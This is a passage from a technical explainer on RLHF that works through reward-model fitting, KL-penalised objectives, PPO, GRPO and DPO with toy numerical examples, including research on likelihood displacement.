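The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges' choices depend only on a single number for each response, which makes odds multiply. If judges favour Canberra over Sydney by 7.4 to 1 and Sydney over "Good question" by 2.7 to 1, the model predicts that they favour Canberra over "Good question" by about 20 to 1, though real judges may not.

Giving each answer a single score can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose three judges compare a short answer, a detailed one and a friendly one. The first ranks them short, detailed, friendly; the second detailed, friendly, short; the third friendly, short, detailed. Each judge is consistent, but their combined choices form a circle, because two of the three prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to short. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal,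 so the reward model predicts 50% for each pair even though the judges split two to one.

Disagreement also causes trouble when people's preferences don't form a circle. If 60% of people always want a formal answer and 40% always want a casual one, the formal answer's score is 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if everyone slightly preferred the formal answer and chose it 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether people are divided. A policy trained on them may serve only the majority.

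Random labelling errors are less harmful. If a fifth of labels were flipped at random, Canberra's win rate over Sydney would fall from 88% to 73% and the score difference would shrink from 2 to about 1, but Canberra would still score higher. But a wrong label has a strong effect when it is the pair's only label. At a score difference of 2, it pushes the scores 7.4 times as hard as a right one, and a large model that sees it repeatedly can memorise it.

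### Writing a critique before scoring

A standard reward model produces its score in one pass, while a generative reward model writes an assessment first. For "It's Sydney", it might write that the answer is wrong because Australia's capital is Canberra, then give a low score. Because the score depends on the assessment, the model can work through a calculation or check requirements one by one before scoring. It is trained for this task, for example by reinforcing assessments that lead to the recorded verdict, unlike a general chat model that is only prompted to act as a judge.

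Developers can also sample several critiques and take a vote. Voting over 32 samples requires the model to write 32 times as much text. In the results that Liu and colleagues collected, it raised the accuracy of J1-Llama-70B, a model of this kind, only slightly, from 72.9% to 73.7% on questions with definite answers.

The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, which writes no critiques, scored 75.1% on the same questions. It also did better at predicting real users' choices, with 70.6% against 66.3%. The models learned from different data, so this isn't a fair test of critiques. Results in mathematics give some reason to expect critiques to help. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted as a judge, scored 89.8%, compared with 77.6% for the overall leader, though Gemini may simply be better at mathematics. Every new response in reinforcement learning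 needs a score, and writing a critique each time takes more compute. Critiques therefore make most sense where answers take effort to check.

### Does higher accuracy make a better training signal?

How well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt. The reward models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

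Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team trained the same policy, a supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, because they started from a different model than the policy did or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a leading reward model's recipe rather than download the finished reward model.

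In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough among the responses the policy writes. They measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a sample's score from the mean. The toy model writes Canberra, Sydney and "Good question" with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so scores of 2, 0 and −1 have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96.

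Suppose another reward model scores the same three samples 0.02, 0 and −0.01, and its scores differ widely only for gibberish that the policy almost never produces. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance is about 0.0001, so training barely favors one sample over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

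The test used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and an existing reward model that defined the true reward in place of human judges. All the reward models in the table have scores on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's samples | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
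| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's samples. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the team deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

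Accuracy still matters, especially in longer runs. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could eventually fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise as much. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a developer learns more by checking accuracy and variance on the policy's own samples than from a leaderboard.

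## Adjusting token probabilities with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to update the policy in small steps that make high-scoring responses more probable. A training run involves thousands of these updates.

### The objective and its ideal solution

Training tries to maximise

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The average is over the policy's own samples. β (beta) is the reward subtracted for each nat of the policy's divergence from the reference model.

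Without the KL term, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward. That might be fine for a question about a capital city, but everyone who asked for a short poem about the sea would get the same poem.

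With the KL term, the best policy has an exact formula. Writing the divergence out as a sum over responses y gives

objective = Σ policy(y) × [r(y) − β × log(policy(y) / reference(y))]

Now define a target distribution:

target(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(target(y) / reference(y)) + β × log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

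objective = β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when the policy equals the target, so the best policy is the target. As *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out, the same proof justifies variational inference, a standard statistical method for approximating one distribution with another.

Take the copying model from the quiz-page example as the reference, and suppose the reward model scores its three continuations 2, 0 and −1.

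| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference × exp(reward) | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.20 | 1.478 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Another quiz question | −1 | 0.50 | 0.184 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the ideal policy has an average reward of 1.41 and a divergence of 0.74, so its objective is 0.67. A policy that always answered "Canberra" would have an average reward of 2, but its divergence of 1.61 would reduce its objective to 0.39.

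Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to the others by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because it cancels in Z, so the reward model's scores don't need a common zero point across prompts here. The reference model still has a large effect. At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a score 13.8 points higher to become as likely as a response that the reference model gives nearly every time.

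Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that RLHF works more because of the KL term than because of reward maximisation, since reinforcement learning without the term degrades a model's text, while other methods that match a target distribution work well. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats RLHF as a special case of such matching. The argument now looks too strong, because many projects that train models to reason have turned off the KL penalty, according to the RLHF Book. The collapse argument applies to the best policy for the objective, and a run that takes a limited number of small steps can stop far short of that policy.

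In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes RLHF as an "exponential tilting" of the original distribution. He argues that this helps when the goal is stable but reduces flexibility when later users want different things. Lowering β makes the tilt steeper and leaves less of the original variety.

Developers can't compute the ideal policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a list of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ responses of just ten tokens. Developers could instead filter the reference model's samples. At β = 1, keeping every "Canberra", 13.5% of the "Sydney" samples and 5% of the quiz questions would reproduce the ideal policy exactly, but would take an average of 3.8 draws for each response kept. Long responses would usually take far more draws, and the sampling would have to be repeated for every request.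 Training the policy moves most of that computation to before release. Direct preference optimization (DPO), covered in the next section, uses the ideal policy's formula to avoid the reward model.

### One step of the policy gradient

To improve the policy, the training program has to work out how the average reward changes as each parameter changes. This list of rates of change is the gradient, written ∇. The average reward is Σ policy(y) × r(y), and the rewards don't depend on the policy's parameters, so its gradient is Σ r(y) × ∇policy(y). For any positive function, ∇policy(y) = policy(y) × ∇log policy(y), which gives

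∇(average reward) = Σ policy(y) × r(y) × ∇log policy(y)

This is the policy gradient. Each term is weighted by policy(y), so the sum is an average over the policy's samples. The program can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying the gradient of each response's log probability by its reward, and averaging the results. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, works this way.

The program can also subtract a baseline b from every reward without changing the average gradient. The extra term is b × Σ policy(y) × ∇log policy(y), which equals b × ∇Σ policy(y). Since the probabilities always sum to one, this gradient is zero. A natural baseline is the mean reward for the prompt, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Suppose the scores in the example were 102, 100 and 99. Without a baseline, sampling a quiz question would cause a large update that made that response more likely,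 and "Canberra" would gain probability over the other responses only after averaging over many samples. With the mean as a baseline, the advantages are 2.1, 0.1 and −0.9, the same as for scores of 2, 0 and −1.

A network's last layer produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the sampled token has probability p, the gradient of its log probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −q with respect to the logit of any other token with probability q. Over all samples, the advantage-weighted gradient for each logit averages to the token's probability times its advantage. The table shows one step for the copying model, with a step size of 1 and three logits that can be adjusted independently.

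| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | 2 | 2.1 | +0.42 | 0.33 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.33 |
| Another quiz question | 0.50 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 0.34 |

On this step, the policy and the reference are still equal, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and the KL term adds nothing to the gradient.

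"Sydney" becomes slightly more likely even though it is wrong, because its reward is above the policy's average of −0.1. After the step, the average is 0.31, so "Sydney" now has a negative advantage. The KL term also matters from here on, and one way to include it is to subtract β × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) from each reward before computing the advantages. At β = 1, the second step gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.24. The updates stop when the probabilities reach 0.75, 0.15 and 0.09, because all three responses then have the same reward after the penalty, 0.67, and every advantage is zero.

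These figures average over all three responses, but a real update uses only the samples it draws. Suppose it draws only a quiz question. The quiz question's logit falls by 0.45, while the logit for "Canberra" rises by 0.18 and that for "Sydney" by 0.27. The wrong city's logit rises more than the right one's because an update that lowers one token's probability raises the other logits in proportion to how likely those tokens already were. Only a sample of "Canberra" or "Sydney" provides information about which city is better.

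### How one score reaches every token

The reward model gives one score to the whole response, but the response's log probability is a sum over its tokens. For a sample with advantage A, the gradient is therefore

A × [∇log p(y₁) + ∇log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The same advantage A multiplies every token's term, but each sampled token's own logit moves by A × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. With an advantage of 1, the logit of a token with probability 0.99 moves by 0.01, and the logit of a token with probability 0.3 moves by 0.7, which is 70 times as much. The largest changes therefore come at positions where the policy gave other tokens substantial probability. In a real network all the logits share parameters, so an update also moves the logits of tokens that weren't in the sample.

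This can penalise harmless tokens. The toy model writes "It's Canberra", "It's Sydney" and "Good question" with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, the mean reward is 0.2, so "It's Sydney" has an advantage of −0.2. An update on that sample lowers the probability of "It's" as well as "Sydney", though nothing is wrong with "It's". Likewise, if one false date gives a 500-token essay a below-average score, the update lowers the probability of all the accurate sentences around it.

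Averaging over many samples corrects this. Responses that start with "It's" have an average reward of 0.5, which is 0.3 above the overall mean. Averaged over all the toy model's samples, the push on the logit of "It's" is 0.8 × 0.3 = +0.24, so the token becomes more likely. Over many samples, each token gets credit for how well responses score after the policy chooses it. But in a long response, hundreds of choices affect a single score, and separating their effects can take a great many samples.

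Value estimates can assign credit with fewer samples. A value model, usually another large language model with a single output, predicts the final score from the text so far. The change in its prediction when a token arrives can serve as that token's advantage. For the toy model, perfect predictions would be:

| Text so far | Predicted final score | Advantage of the newest token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | |
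| It's | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | +1.5 |
| It's Sydney | 0 | −0.5 |
| Good | −1 | −1.2 |

In "It's Sydney", the first token now gets +0.3 and the second gets −0.5. The total is still −0.2, but the penalty applies only to the wrong city.

A real value model has to learn its predictions during training, and a wrong prediction assigns credit to the wrong tokens. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, reduces this problem by combining prediction errors over many later tokens. This relies less on any single prediction but brings back some of the noise from later tokens. The RLHF Book says that researchers haven't settled on the best way to learn a value function from a language model, which is one reason some developers don't use one.

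A third approach is to reward intermediate steps, for example with a process reward model. The program can then credit each step of a calculation with its own reward and the rewards for later steps, so a correct step isn't penalized for earlier mistakes.

Reinforcement learning in other fields usually discounts later rewards, so an action gets less credit for what happens long afterwards. RLHF developers almost always leave discounting out. The score applies to the finished response, so discounting would give the opening words less credit just because they came first.

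### Proximal policy optimization

Sampling long responses is slow, so developers often want more than one update from each batch. But after the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, and large updates based on them can ruin it. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is designed to make repeated updates safer. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. It typically needs four models: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value model. Each round has five steps:

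1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the probability of every sampled token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
3. The value model predicts the remaining reward at each token, and the program computes the advantages.
4. The optimiser adjusts the policy, usually with one to four gradient steps on the same batch.
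5. The value model trains on the rewards that the responses actually received, and the next round begins with new samples.

For each token, the fourth step uses the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its stored probability. The ratio starts at 1 and corrects for the policy having changed since it wrote the samples. PPO then maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

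The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT set ε to 0.2. With that setting, if "Canberra" starts at a probability of 0.25 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.30 no longer increases the formula's value. If "Sydney" starts at 0.75 and has a negative advantage, lowering its probability below 0.60 has no further benefit either. If a token has moved the wrong way, as when "Canberra" falls to 0.15, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient still applies and the update can correct the change.

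*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, states that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range. This is weaker than a cap on how far the policy can move, which is how people sometimes describe clipping. A token's ratio can still drift past the limit when updates on other tokens change the parameters they share. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy within which an update should be reliable. TRPO, an older method, enforces such a region with heavier calculations.

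Clipping limits each token's change in proportion to its current probability, so rare tokens are slow to promote. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one round, but a token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. At 20% per round, the rare token would need about 34 rounds to reach 0.5. DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, sets the upper limit separately from the lower one. Some researchers use DAPO with an upper limit of 28%, which would reduce this to about 25 rounds. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO and omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

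In each round of reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and took one gradient step on each group. The whole run used about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, so the policy answered each prompt roughly eight times over about 500 rounds. The value model started as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model, whatever the size of the policy. Training the largest policy took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twelve times the 4.9 used for SFT but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

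### InstructGPT's KL penalty and pretraining term

Ouyang and colleagues maximised this combined objective:

average of [r(y) − β × log(policy(y) / SFT model(y))] + γ × average of log policy(pretraining text)

The first average covers the policy's responses, with the supervised model as the reference. The second covers text from GPT-3's original training data.

Since the log ratio is also a sum over tokens, the team could apply the KL penalty at each token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the SFT model gives it 0.3, the penalty is β × log 2, or about 0.014 points with InstructGPT's β of 0.02. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a lower probability than the SFT model does, the penalty becomes a small bonus. The reward model's score comes only at the end of the response, but the penalties give the value model and the policy feedback on how far each token's probability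 has moved from the SFT model's.

A β of 0.02 is so small that, in the ideal solution, one extra point of reward would multiply a response's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and even a tenth of a point would multiply them by 148. A policy that reached this solution would put nearly all its probability on the few responses the reward model scores highest. InstructGPT's responses remained varied, so the formula describes the direction of training better than it predicts the finished model. The limited number of rounds and the small updates probably did much to keep the policy near its starting point.

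After reinforcement learning with only the KL penalty, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added the pretraining term, which combines each reinforcement learning update with an ordinary next-token update on pretraining text. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as sampled responses and a weight γ of 27.8.

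This reduced the performance drops on all the affected tests, with little effect on which outputs labelers preferred. The model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but still trailed it on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" to mean this version unless they say otherwise.

Raising β alone lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to text the policy writes in response to customers' prompts. The penalty can keep the policy close to the reference on that text while changes to shared parameters damage skills that those prompts rarely use. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on a much wider range of text.

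### Group relative policy optimization

PPO's value model takes a lot of memory, and in many setups it is as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which removes it. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response i as

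Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the toy model writes "It's Canberra" once, "It's Sydney" twice and "Good question" once. The scores are 2, 0, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.09. The advantages are 1.61 for "It's Canberra", −0.23 for each "It's Sydney" and −1.15 for "Good question". The program assigns each response's advantage to all of its tokens, then updates the policy with PPO's clipped formula and draws a new group.

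GRPO is therefore simpler, but it doesn't assign separate credit to each token in a response. In each "It's Sydney" sample, both tokens get −0.23. GRPO needs other samples to establish that "It's" is harmless, which helps explain why developers usually draw many more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO.

It usually handles the KL penalty differently as well. InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas standard GRPO adds a separate KL term to the loss. For each sample, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates the divergence as

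reference(y)/policy(y) − log(reference(y)/policy(y)) − 1

This comes to 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19 if the policy has doubled a response's probability, and 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31 if the policy has halved it. The plain log ratio would be 0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. Both expressions equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's samples, but the longer expression is never negative, even for a single sample.

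Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.01 give exactly the same advantages as 2, 0, 0 and −1. This can speed up training when a reward model's scores barely differ, the problem that Razin and colleagues studied. It can also produce strong updates from meaningless differences between equally good responses.

For example, if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and one response in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65. If four in eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which reduces these advantages to 0.875 and 0.5. The RLHF Book notes the drawback that a single success on a very hard question then counts for less, although it may be the most useful sample in the batch. Apart from a constant factor, Dr. GRPO's advantages are the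 same as those of RLOO, a version of REINFORCE in which each response's baseline is the average score of the others in its group.

When all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient. This is common with right-or-wrong rewards, so DAPO keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. A reward model rarely gives different responses exactly the same score, so preference tuning needs this filter less.

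A token's weight in the loss also depends on how the loss is averaged. The original GRPO averages within each response first, so a token in a 100-token response carries ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Each token in a long bad response is therefore penalized less than one in a short bad response, which may let the model keep producing long, rambling wrong answers. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries now average over all the tokens in the batch instead, which gives each token equal weight.

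GSPO, another variant, clips one ratio for the whole response, whereas PPO and GRPO normally clip each token's ratio separately. With per-token clipping, an important but initially unlikely token can reach its limit and stop contributing to the update while the ordinary words around it still contribute. A single ratio matches the reward, which also applies to the whole response, and avoids the unstable ratios that individual tokens can produce in long responses from large models.

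### Which tokens change

If updates are largest where the policy spread its probability across several tokens, a tuned model should differ from its starting point much more at some positions than at others. The most detailed recent measurements come from training on mathematics with checkable answers, which uses the same kind of update. Preference tuning could affect more positions, since tone and formatting involve the whole response.

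*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. Each trained model answered competition problems 32 times. At every position in those answers, the team computed the next-token probabilities of the trained model and the base model, given the same preceding text. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that share no possible tokens. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only options, raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.03, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 gives 0.13.

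The divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions in the model trained with DAPO and over 98% in the one trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe. The DAPO run had no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't be the only reason changes are sparse. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, spread across the whole response. The team mostly compared only the tokens likely enough for the models to sample, but estimates over the full distributions showed the same pattern.

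The base model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions, as the 1 − p rule would suggest. The rule isn't the whole explanation, because DAPO also changed some confident predictions, while SimpleRL changed fewer. To test the effect of clipping, the team trained a smaller model with upper clipping limits of 20% and 28%. The 20% limit left more positions unchanged, but its largest changes were larger.

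Changes in token probabilities were largest on average near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where it formats the answer and stops. The changes weren't tied to particular words. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at heavily changed positions, but the probabilities barely changed at most of the places it appeared.

The team then tested whether these few changes mattered. As the base model wrote an answer, they replaced a small share of its tokens with the trained model's choices, and its performance gradually rose to the trained model's level. Making a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction lowered the trained model's performance to the base level. These results are stronger evidence that the changes matter than the divergences alone, which only show where the two models differ. They suggest that a few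 early or pivotal tokens can determine how the rest of an answer develops, since every later token depends on them.

At the heavily changed positions, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. This fits the ideal solution, in which every response's probability starts from its reference probability. Some methods also raise tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reported similar measurements on 30 hard mathematics problems that the base model had each solved at most twice in eight attempts. Its method, RLRT, reverses the signals from a teacher model to encourage exploration. With RLRT, the tuned and base models shared only about half of their top 20 tokens at heavily changed positions. RLRT also made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the most likely choice more than ten times as often as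 the other methods tested.

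## Training directly on pairs without a reward model

PPO and GRPO need a score for every new sample, so developers usually train a reward model first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or new samples.

### From the ideal policy to a loss

The ideal policy for the KL-penalized objective gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for that policy. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy and solve for the reward:

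r(y) = β × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) + β × log Z

Any policy is therefore ideal for some set of rewards, and this formula gives them. Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between their scores. If w is the winner and l is the loser, subtracting one reward from the other leaves

r(w) − r(l) = β × [log(policy(w) / reference(w)) − log(policy(l) / reference(l))]

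Call the part in square brackets the gap. Putting β × gap into the reward model's loss, in place of the score difference, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × gap)

To compute the gap, a program runs the policy and the frozen reference model on two responses that already exist.

Rafailov and colleagues call β × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) the implicit reward. In the quiz-page example, the reference probabilities of "Canberra", "Sydney" and another quiz question were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the scores were 2, 0 and −1. The ideal policy at β = 1 has implicit rewards of 1.33, −0.67 and −1.67. Each is log Z = 0.67 below the original score, so the differences between the implicit rewards are the same as those between the scores.

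DPO also keeps the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry model. It can't represent preferences that run in a circle, for example.

### What one training step does

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the gap is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Judges choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" 88% of the time, so at β = 1 the average loss is lowest at a gap of 2, as it was for the reward model's scores. The reference odds of Canberra to Sydney are 2 to 3, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by e² to give 4.9 to 1. The ideal policy from reinforcement learning has the same odds, 0.75 to 0.15. At β = 0.5, the target odds rise to 36 to 1.

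The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × (1 − P) × [∇log policy(w) − ∇log policy(l)]

where P = σ(β × gap) is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the judge's choice. A training step pushes the winner's log probability up and the loser's down. As in reward model training, the factor 1 − P weakens the push on pairs that the model already orders correctly. At β = 1 it falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.12 at a gap of 2. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

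A positive gap only means that the policy favors the winner more than the reference model did. Suppose training has moved "Canberra" from 0.20 to 0.25 and "Sydney" from 0.30 to 0.28. The gap is 0.29, so the pair already has less effect on training, but the policy still gives the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Comparing two responses directly also helps with credit assignment. In the pair "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney", the first token has the same context in both responses, so its two gradient terms cancel and the update acts only on the choice of city. After two responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts and their gradient terms no longer cancel, so training still lowers the probability of an accurate sentence late in a losing essay.

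### When the preferred response becomes less likely

If the three continuations had independent logits, one gradient step of size 1 at β = 1 would raise Canberra's logit by 0.5 and lower Sydney's by 0.5. The new probabilities would be 0.33 for Canberra, 0.18 for Sydney and 0.49 for another quiz question. When logits are independent, a step on two single-token responses always makes the preferred one more likely. But in a real network the logits share parameters, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so the preferred response can become less likely while the loss falls.

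| | Canberra | Sydney | Another quiz question | DPO loss | −log probability of "Canberra" | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Good result | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Bad result | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.24 |

Both trained policies have Canberra-to-Sydney odds of 3 to 1, so they have the same DPO loss. In the bad result, most of the probability Sydney lost went to the quiz question, as did some of Canberra's. Comparisons that included the quiz question would help, because they would also set its odds against the other two.

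Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log probabilities of preferred responses. Earlier researchers had blamed it on small models, long responses or large numbers of examples. Razin and colleagues reproduced it by running DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives average probabilities before DPO and at the largest drop.

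| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah" |

The result in the first row is harmless because the answer still means yes. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made opposite, or at least doubtful, answers more likely.

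The cause is how a network computes logits. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Suppose each vector had just one entry, for agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. Moving it one unit lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them grows as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" started at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they would end at 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and training changes them as well as the hidden state. Still, Razin and colleagues prove that the more the preferred token's vector resembles the rejected token's, the less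 probability the preferred token gains, or the more it loses.

For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the dot product of the preferred response's sum with itself. They call the result the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. When they trained models on subsets of UltraFeedback with different scores, the preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and became more likely when the score was low. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the effect.

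In one experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to a set of unsafe prompts. They labeled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to rank the responses when both refused or both complied. They then ran DPO on these pairs only to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new prompts. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability from refusals to compliance.

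### Remedies for displacement

One remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, so that training also raises the preferred response's own probability. With a weight of 1, the total loss in the toy example starts at 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. The good result would lower it to 1.18, and the bad one only to 2.10. The term therefore favors the good result, but moving towards the bad one would still lower the loss.

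Razin and colleagues compared this with filtering the data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which mostly paired a refusal with a compliant response. Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses also avoided the problem.

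The models were small, and the task had an unusual number of near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there may be mostly harmless. In open-ended chat, it is hard to tell where the lost probability goes. A developer can at least monitor the log probability of the preferred responses as well as the loss, and avoid pairs whose two responses make the same choice.

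### IPO, KTO and SimPO

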